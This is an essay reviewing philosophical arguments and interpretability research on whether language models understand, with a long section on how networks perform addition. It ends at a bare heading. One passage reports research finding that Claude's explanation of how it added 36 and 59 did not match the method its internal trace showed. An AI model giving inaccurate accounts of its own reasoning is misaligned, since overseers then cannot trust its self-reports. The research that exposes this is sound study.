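Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a related argument about intelligence in a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. On their account, general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. A calculator does not qualify because it lacks breadth.

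The commentary's four authors mainly argue that it is unfair to hold AI systems to a stricter test of intelligence than people, who judge one another by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sort the evidence into levels. The lowest level includes adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges in a Turing test, who try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which the four authors do not require of AI systems because few people reach that level.

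It also rejects several other requirements for intelligence. Physical movement is not necessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Intelligence also doesn't require acting without a prompt, since people would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly but never spoke unprompted. The commentary answers the objection that language models lack a model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This is Woodward's test of a good explanation, used here as an ability-based account of understanding.

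In a comment on the *Daily Nous* article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the stricter test is fair. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but they would rightly stop trusting a glance if they learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, people have good reason to infer intelligence from another person's answers, because they know that person has a human brain. The inference is weaker for a machine built to produce humanlike answers.

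Maudlin's comparison also applies to Cappelen and Dever, whose 99% figure comes from a world in which nearly everything that talked was a person. They reply that people do not seem to rely on outward form, since they readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. But writers decide which of their fictional creatures have minds, so readers' success with them does not show skill at recognizing minds. Maudlin's objection shows that one has to examine AI systems more closely, as a suspicious shopper might cut the apple open, but it does not show that they lack intelligence.

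Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers have optimized language models to give the outward signs of thought, so it is circular to use those signs as proof of thought. Salvaggio thinks people should say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, because "knows" suggests more, such as caring about the truth.

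The circularity is real for tests of how human a conversation seems, but it is less serious for tests whose right answers do not depend on anyone's impression, such as whether a proof is valid. A law student trains for the bar exam, and nobody thinks this makes the result worthless if the student can handle cases unlike the practice questions. Salvaggio partly concedes this, writing that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Salvaggio's other examples, such as writing about police brutality or comforting a lonely person, depend more on experience than on knowledge of facts.

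Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus stress in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that quite different processes can produce the same behavior. They cite a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often matched. But people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the material included warnings of uncertainty.

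This evidence is useful, but it does not count against judging by behavior, because the models' misplaced confidence was itself behavior. It was revealed by a better test than checking whether final verdicts match. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argued that AI had solved only isolated, often obscure mathematical problems by recombining known methods. That argument is weaker now, because AI systems have since solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

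### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define as the ability to give answers that are often approximately true and relevant across a suitably wide range of prompts. This breadth distinguishes a language model from a calculator. People also have "worldly knowledge", which draws on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the world. Yildirim and Paul ask how much worldly knowledge a language model's instrumental knowledge contains.

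A translation system might translate well by learning how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another, without representing anything that the phrases describe.

Researchers asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. All ten times, GPT-4 said that balancing the ball on the box is generally easier, which matched the researchers' own intuition. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier.

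The two questions describe the same physical situation, so someone who pictured the objects would answer both the same way. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, based on how often such words occur together in text. That method would work for common phrases but be less accurate for rare ones.

This test used one pair of questions on a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how current models would answer. Asking one question ten times also provides less evidence than asking ten different questions. But the method is good because it changes the wording without changing the problem, which should not affect a system that works from the problem itself.

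Yildirim and Paul also explain how predicting text might lead to worldly knowledge. A network has too few weights to memorize all its training text, so it has to compress it. One good way to compress many descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall, as the program EQUATION does and LOOK-UP does not. But there are many other ways to compress the same text, and they admit that expecting a network to find this one takes "a leap of faith". They note that when Abdou and colleagues compared a text-only model's representation of colours with human perception, the correlation was only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul expect better models to do better, but colour is a simple subject next to physics or social life. They also point out that most tasks require only a rough model of the world, so a system may not need a more detailed one.

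Goddu and colleagues, who think that language models are tools, deny that the models have knowledge even in this limited sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the new term as an attempt to avoid confusing what AI systems can do with human states of mind. The term avoids some of that confusion but leaves the old question open, because people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether instrumental knowledge is a kind of knowledge or a substitute for it.

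### Competence before comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that comprehension is an effect of having many competences. He thought people generally assume the reverse. In an interview with Big Think, he said that parents send their children to university to acquire comprehension, which they regard as the source of competence, and look down on drill and practice.

Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, traced what he called competence without comprehension to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. In 1868 a critic complained that Darwin's theory allowed something to make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this accurately described natural selection. Turing showed that a machine can similarly calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, so an electronic adder has competence without comprehension.

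Sceptics can welcome this phrase because it describes what they think language models have. Dennett also advised against crediting an animal with comprehension if its competence can be explained without it, which is nearly the opposite of Cappelen and Dever's advice. But on his view comprehension consists of competences, so a machine with enough of the right ones would comprehend, as a person does. For arithmetic, these might include the abilities that Rapaport said calculators lack.

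His advice also needs careful reading, because a mechanical explanation counts against comprehension only if the mechanism is limited, as ELIZA's rules are. Otherwise, a complete explanation in terms of neurons would show that people comprehend nothing.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Defenders of a model-based account want to identify the mechanism behind understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They describe three levels of understanding and look for evidence of each inside language models.

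*Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. A text may mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name or describe it as San Francisco's most famous landmark. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Templeton and colleagues, who found a "feature" for the bridge, a pattern in the network's internal activity, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. It was most active only when the bridge itself came up, so it did not simply stand for bridges or landmarks. Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

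*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of how things change. Researchers traced connections of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. A network that understands addition in this way computes sums with a compact circuit instead of recalling memorized ones. Researchers have found such a circuit in small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

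Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that a model always works at these levels. It may also repeat memorized passages, rely on which words usually follow others, or use heuristics, and it may do several of these at once. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, instead of whether language models in general understand. Keller and Eisenmann similarly object to the view that thought is all or nothing, so that a model cannot think at all if it fails any task on which people succeed.

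If a model uses both understanding and shortcuts, users cannot tell from a correct answer which one produced it, and the two may give different answers to the next question.

Cappelen and Dever also think that models understand, but they doubt this kind of evidence. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates one part of a network, and it looks like a dog's snout. The researchers, not the network, have labelled it a snout. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina became active whenever someone thought about Aristotle, this would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

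The bridge experiment partly answers this worry because it tested the feature's effects instead of relying only on its label. Strengthening the feature made Claude talk about the bridge. There is no reason to expect that strengthening an Argentina-shaped pattern would make anyone talk about Argentina. Beckmann and Queloz add that training may give a feature the function of representing the bridge, since training keeps whatever helps the network predict correctly. If so, it is an error when the feature becomes active for the wrong thing, like misapplying a concept.

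Cappelen and Dever also argue that researchers might look inside a system that reasons and fail to find any reasoning. They imagine a speaker who forms sentences using rough shortcuts, while other people's corrections keep the results grammatical. They would say that this speaker follows the rules of grammar. The difference between following the rules and using corrected shortcuts may not matter in everyday conversation. But people can only correct mistakes they notice, so the shortcuts may break the rules in a kind of sentence that has never come up.

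### Ned Block's machine

Any argument that a system understands because it answers well has to deal with a machine that Block imagined. Programmers list every message a judge could type first, write a sensible reply to each, then list everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To make the task easier, they imagine how Block's Aunt Bubbles would respond. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the machine might tell the judge to ask her nephew, who is a professor. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply.

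Block describes a machine that looks up its answers, and its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. It would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles herself, yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a juke-box". He thinks looking up an answer is an unintelligent way to produce one, whatever does it, so he is not objecting that the machine works differently from a person.

The machine would have to be enormous. Suppose a model has 50,000 possible tokens, and consider only messages exactly 20 tokens long, or roughly fifteen words. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of the tokens, so the number of possible messages is:

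50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per message would need about 100 trillion entries for every atom. Most of these messages are gibberish, but even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10⁷⁰ would remain. Block's judge may also type gibberish, so Aunt Bubbles needs replies to those messages too.

Defenders of AI understanding treat a system's good answers as evidence that it understands. A network with a trillion weights, or adjustable numbers, is far too small to store separate answers to a large share of possible questions. If it still answers that many well, it must be working many of the answers out from something more general. A lookup table could give the same answers in an imaginary universe, but on this view that possibility shows only that the evidence is not conclusive.

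Block thinks the machine's size is irrelevant because he is attacking a definition. If being intelligent simply meant passing the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. One coherent description of such a machine is therefore enough to refute the definition, even if nobody could build it. Maudlin, who raises the same objection to the *Nature* commentary, also calls the size "beside the point".

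Both sides are right, one about what understanding is and the other about what counts as evidence of it. Block's machine refutes the claim that understanding is nothing more than giving good answers, and it is a serious problem for an ability-based account that counts only answers. It does not show that good answers are poor evidence of understanding. Block himself says that performance is evidence of competence, meaning the underlying ability.

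The calculation rules out one enormous table, but not a large collection of heuristics, which could easily fit into a network and might answer most ordinary questions well. It also does not rule out small tables for small subjects. For example, there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, so a network that gets all of them right could have stored them.

### Arguments that try to explain the evidence away

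Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common ways of debunking claims that language models have minds.

Robustness arguments cite a model's failures as evidence that it doesn't understand. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student has memorized the answers or cheated, because someone who understood arithmetic would do well on all of them. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a task but fails when someone changes the wording slightly, understanding is no longer the best explanation of its success.

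Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but warn that a failure can have other causes. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. In that case, the mistake reflects a limit on the model's input more than an inability to count.

People also make systematic mistakes about things they understand. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people have no memory or cannot understand questions. Early or small language models often made the same mistake about Moses.

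These comparisons are a good defence against single failures, but they are less convincing when a defender cannot say what interfered. The tokens explain the trouble with "strawberry", but nothing similar obviously explains why GPT-4 reversed its answer when a ball became a sphere. A defender who attributes every failure to interference without identifying it makes the claim of understanding untestable.

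Etiological arguments explain a behavior by causes that don't involve understanding. A classic example is the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do sums but was responding to his questioners' posture. Critics of language models similarly say that a model produces humanlike text because developers trained it on human text.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that neither strategy is decisive and that both tend to be circular. An explanation in terms of training rules out understanding only if training could not have produced it, which is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply similarly with a character called Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems at a blackboard by watching his audience and continuing whichever line makes their eyes light up. He becomes so sensitive to them that he can prove minor results and use these to prove larger ones. Cappelen and Dever say that at some point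 he is simply a mathematician with an unusual method. One could object that the audience is doing the mathematics, but a language model can work without an audience.

An etiological argument, which explains a behavior by how the system was trained, works better for some behaviors than for others. Training completely explains a chatbot's remark that it feels lonely, because people often write such things and the model would say it whether or not it felt anything. Training on human text explains much less when a model solves a new problem correctly.

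Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism, on which people's habit of attributing mental states to language models is a reasonable starting point that further evidence can overturn. The habit is more trustworthy for states that require little, such as knowledge, belief and desire, than for conscious experience. A model's beliefs, like a dog's, need not be exactly like a person's. This view is easier to defend than Cappelen and Dever's, mainly because each claim about a model can be accepted or rejected separately.

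### Where the facts could decide

No experiment would change Searle's mind, since he would expect a computer without understanding to be able to pass any test. Nor can experiments show whether knowledge requires having needs of one's own, as those who think of AI as a tool may hold. But much of the disagreement depends on how trained networks actually work:

- When a network gives correct answers, has it learned a general rule, stored the cases, or put together a set of shortcuts? Beckmann and Queloz expect all three, in different proportions for different tasks.
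- Does a network that learns to predict text come to represent the things the text describes, and does it use that representation? Yildirim and Paul thought this possible but expected it to be partial. Goddu and colleagues deny that prediction alone can yield knowledge of causes.
- When a model states something true, does anything inside it distinguish the truth from a plausible falsehood, and does this affect what it says? Cappelen and Dever's account of knowledge needs a model's inclinations to follow the truth, and Farrell and colleagues say that models have no conception of truth at all.
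- Does a model still succeed when a problem looks unfamiliar but has the same underlying structure? A system that understands the problem should usually do so, while one that relies on shortcuts should fail wherever the shortcuts stop working.

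## How trained networks do arithmetic

A network that does arithmetic correctly may have learned a general rule, memorized the answers or combined shortcuts. Researchers can test which more easily in arithmetic because every answer is clearly right or wrong and they can list all the problems of a given size.

Small networks trained only on sums can learn an exact rule. Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and their methods are less tidy.

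### From memorized sums to a rule

Much of the research uses modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The number of possible sums is finite; with 113 numbers, for example, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769. Researchers train a network on some of these sums and test it on the rest.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a network trained on arithmetic can soon get all its training sums right but do badly on new ones, as if it had memorized the answers. After much more training, its score on new sums can suddenly rise. The researchers called this "grokking", after a science fiction word for understanding something completely.

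In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a very small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, had learned to add. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains, the network maps each number to a rotation around a circle and then combines the rotations.

A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network has no dial to turn, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on the circle. Two formulas from trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

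- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5:

- cos(a + b) = (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.87

The only hour with these two values is 2 o'clock. The cosine alone would not be enough, because 10 o'clock has the same one.

The network uses several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. On the ordinary clock face, 2 and 3 are only 30° apart, so a small error could turn one into the other. On a second circle, each number is 150° further round than the last, so 2 and 3 are far apart. An answer that fits every circle is therefore much more likely to be correct than one that fits only the first.

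Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the network's weights and activity and by removing parts of the computation. They also found that the sudden improvement follows a gradual change. The network first memorizes its training sums. Further training slowly strengthens the circuit for the rule, but the memorized answers still interfere with it, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. The score on new sums jumps only when training removes the memorized answers.

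The network answers its training sums correctly throughout the later phases, so its score on them doesn't show that it has changed from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. The result is also relevant to Crawford's description of AI as statistical analysis. The network learned a rule that nobody had supplied, whereas the statistician who studied falling objects had to supply the form of the rule.

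*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn quite different circuits for the same task. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a network uses a particular method just because another network does. This variation need not count against understanding, since people also add in different ways.

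### One circuit for numbers and letters

People who can add 17 and 19 can also find f + 19 when told that f = 17, without learning addition again. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether the same is true of a small transformer. They trained it on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. A typical problem gave c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, then asked for f + 19, which is 36.

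The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs in every form. If 1 + 3 was excluded, for example, the network also never saw c + 3 when c was 1. The trained network got 99.4% of the excluded sums right. It also got 99.6% right when letters appeared in positions where it had never seen them. Memorized sums could not explain this, because the network had never seen the answers.

One part of the network finds the number that a letter stands for and passes it to another part, which does the adding. Just before the addition, the network's activity was almost the same whether the problem contained numbers or letters standing for those numbers. When Exoo and colleagues ran the adding part alone on all 3,481 pairs, it got 99.94% right. The network first learned to add plain numbers, and later learned to feed the values of letters into the same circuit.

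On a model-based account, this is a very clear case of a learned rule. But the network works with only 59 numbers and 12 letters, and Rapaport would say that it lacks a theory of arithmetic as much as a calculator does. It also had to train on at least a quarter of all the number pairs before it could handle the rest. A language model could never train on that large a share of the sums of long numbers.

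### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three language models. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Height along the helix corresponds to a number's size, and position around it corresponds to the number's place in a repeating cycle. The four main cycles have lengths of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the cycle of 10 gives the last digit.

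On the cycle of 10, each step is 36°, so in the sum 36 + 59, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together these make 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the cycle of 100, each step is only 3.6°, and the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. If the angles were exact, this cycle alone would give the answer. But neighbouring numbers are so close together that a small error would matter, and the shorter cycles help to tell them apart.

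To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its activity for the first number with values calculated from the helix for a different number. This pushed GPT-J towards the answer for the new number almost as strongly as inserting its real activity for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work.

This intervention is good evidence that the model uses the helix, but there is less evidence about how it combines two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect it uses the trigonometric formulas, but could not find the step where it does so. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which was the most accurate of the three models.

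### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths that run in parallel when the model answers without writing out any steps.

One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. It has a stored entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum must end in 5. The right answer is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

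Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give a sound method for adding small numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The method uses a stored entry, but people who add on paper also rely on memorized sums of single digits, so this is not mere memorization. The method does not extend easily to long numbers, because the estimate for two twenty-digit numbers would still have to be off by less than 5, which requires extraordinary precision.

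The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 in texts that do not look like sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The entry became active just before the model predicted the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 also helped to predict a time in a table of astronomical measurements.

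This reuse is better evidence of a general ability than a high score on sums written in the usual way. A pocket calculator adds the numbers someone types in, but Claude 3.5 Haiku must also have some mechanism for determining when to add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues did not work out how it does this. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes, so the trace of 36 + 59 may be tidier than most.

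### An explanation that did not match

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, but the trace showed no sign of this method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model's explanation of a sum can differ from the method it used because it learned the two separately. The model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do sums in a single step without any such guidance, and training produces whatever method works.

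The mismatch is strong evidence that a model's account of how it works can be wrong, but weaker evidence that the model does not understand addition. The method it described is correct, and a model can follow it by writing out the steps. People also do many things well without being able to explain how.

When a pupil who has learned to carry explains an answer, the explanation normally describes what the pupil did, so a teacher can use it to find out why the answer is wrong. Claude can also explain how to add, but that explanation had no apparent part in producing 95. Someone who thinks that understanding means connecting what one can say with what one can do would count this as evidence against Claude understanding addition.

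### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general rule or memorized answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024) reports that individual units respond to simple patterns in the numbers. Given 226 − 68, for example, one unit in Llama3-8B becomes active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each unit has a small effect, but the effects add up. Suppose one unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers that end in 8. Only 158, the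 correct answer, fits all three.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one kind of pattern at a time. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. Many answers to the problems that fitted were still correct, partly because other heuristics supported them. The researchers also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training. The heuristics developed gradually and already explained most of the success of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. They found no sign of one method replacing another, as happens in grokking.

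This result and the helix result, which covers two of the same models, seem to conflict, but they may describe much of the same machinery, one unit by unit and the other as a whole. A unit that responds whenever a sum is even follows a cycle of 2, and one that responds to a particular last digit follows a cycle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that combinations of such cycles, together with a number's size, described the important units in GPT-J fairly well. When they replaced the units' real activity with these descriptions, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

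Researchers still disagree about whether the way language models add counts as an algorithm. A model that carried out the clock method exactly would get every sum right, while GPT-J gets about one in five wrong even with numbers below 100. It is reasonable to describe this either as a rule carried out inaccurately or as heuristics that work well together. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time may work differently.

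### Why carries cause mistakes

Longer sums create another problem because a language model writes its answer from left to right, and the first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the right end. People adding on paper avoid this by starting on the right, so they know each carry before they need it.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that several models predict carries in addition by looking only one digit ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293. The tens digits add up to 13, so 1 carries into the hundreds and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. The units add up to 12, so there is a carry and the answer is 402. A model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

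Baeumel and colleagues tested addition in Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2, all of which write numbers one digit at a time. The models did well when the tens digits alone determined the carry into the hundreds, and tended to fail when those digits added up to 9, because the carry then depends on the units digits. Probes of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B also supported the explanation that the models look only one digit ahead. When these models were about to write the hundreds digit, the probes could rarely recover the answer's units digit from their activity.

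The limit is not strict. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that always had to guess in the difficult cases would get 97.4% of first digits right in sums of two numbers, but Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%. The 97.4% figure is too high, because the calculation treats all totals from adding two digits as equally common, when 9 is the most common. Gemma-2-9B must therefore do better than guessing at least some of the time.

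In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents a carry as a smoothly varying quantity, which they call the carry potential, instead of as a whole number. The carry potential for a column is the total of the column to its right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of this sum. If the model's estimate is slightly off, it can fall on the wrong side of a whole number and give the wrong carry.

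The table applies this formula to four of Baeumel and colleagues' examples, for the carry into the hundreds column.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Units digits add up to | Carry potential | Correct carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 | 0 |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 11 | 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 | 1 |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 5 | 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15 | 1 |

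The two sums in the middle are the kinds that caused trouble, and their carry potentials are very close to 1. The two explanations differ over a sum such as 250 + 140, whose carry potential is 0.90. A model that looks one digit ahead would have to guess, because the tens digits add up to 9, while a model with a slightly inaccurate estimate would usually be right.

Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from Qwen3-4B's internal activity even when the model wrote a wrong one. They used this to correct some of its mistakes by checking the column total against the carry potential. Errors like these look more like slips in addition than correct answers to a different operation, such as Kripke's quus.

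Multiplication goes wrong in a different way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would make sense if the model tracks the cycle of 2 more reliably than the cycle of 10. But Bolton and colleagues did not find this pattern in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, which were also much less accurate.

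### How accurate are larger models?

The leading models of 2025 made the same kinds of mistake, but on longer numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

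Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In the other, it misaligned the two numbers, as if one had extra zeros at the end. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and a leftover group of one or two makes the numbers harder to align.

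Even a small chance of error adds up over a long sum. Bie and colleagues found that many carrying errors occur roughly independently. A sum of two 75-digit numbers typically has about 15 difficult carries. If a model gets 1% of such carries wrong, its chance of getting all 15 right is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%.

Newer models are better at multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. There are far too many such products for a model to have memorized them all, but the models may have memorized some of the answers tested. The test repeated the same seven problems five times each, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is striking enough that people may well have published the answer.

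A model that writes out its working avoids the main difficulty, because it can add from right to left. For 147 + 255, it can write that 7 + 5 is 12, that 4 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 10, and that 1 + 2 plus the carried 1 is 4. Each carry is then in the text, so the model never has to look ahead, though it still has to copy every digit into the right column. Reasoning models do not always add this way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, made mistakes when Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer.

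A code tool helps more. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly perfect on long sums when it could run short programs, and its few mistakes came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems now often use tools for large calculations, so the errors researchers find in models without tools are less common in the products people use.

### Do these networks understand addition?

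Someone who holds a model-based account can give different answers for different networks. The small networks that learned modular addition have an internal rule that covers every case in that narrow subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a workable method for small sums, and GPT-J has something rougher. Beckmann and Queloz expected this kind of mixture.

On an ability-based account, whether a system understands addition depends on which abilities count. A cheap calculator adds long numbers better than any of the language models that Bie and colleagues tested without a tool. But a calculator cannot work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. If understanding addition includes knowing when it applies, language models do better than calculators even though they make more mistakes.

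Defenders of AI understanding can also point out that people who understand addition still make slips when they carry. This defence is more convincing for arithmetic than for GPT-4's confusion about balls and spheres, because researchers have found a plausible cause of the models' arithmetic slips. A sceptic can reply that people who understand addition know they are prone to errors in long sums, so they reach for a pencil. Whether a model understands its limits this way depends partly on whether it uses its tools when it needs them, which Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did, but not always.

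These findings would not persuade Searle or Goddu and colleagues, whose main arguments do not depend on which method a network uses. But they make it harder to maintain that any knowledge of arithmetic in a network belongs to its makers. The small networks were trained only on sums and their answers. Nobody gave them the method of adding by rotation, and Nanda and colleagues had to examine a network's internal computations to discover that it used this method.

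## Whether predictive models learn how the world works

The networks that learned modular addition found a rule that nobody had given them. But a sum contains everything needed to work out its answer. Most data come from a process that they do not show directly, as temperature readings come from the weather. Researchers disagree about whether a network that only learns to predict such data also learns about the process behind them.

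### The traffic-light argument

Goddu and colleagues, who compare language models to maps and abacuses, ask the reader to imagine coloured lights on a wall that repeat in the order green, yellow, red. Anyone could predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change the sequence. They argue that predicting from observations, however many, cannot give a grasp of what it is for one thing to make another happen. They think people learn this by acting, and they cite evidence that children's idea of a cause develops from experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

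The opposing view is that predicting something well enough requires representing its cause. A traffic light that shows three colours in a fixed order is too simple to require this, since rules like "after red comes green" are enough. But suppose the light turns green only when a car is waiting, and the observer can also hear the street. The observer would then predict best by working out how the colours depend on the cars.

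A model that predicts well might still rely on correlations rather than causes. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. To find out whether a network has learned more than correlations, researchers have to check what happens when something changes. They usually do this in small artificial settings, where they know exactly which process produced the data, and then look for a world model of that process inside the network.

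### Othello-GPT

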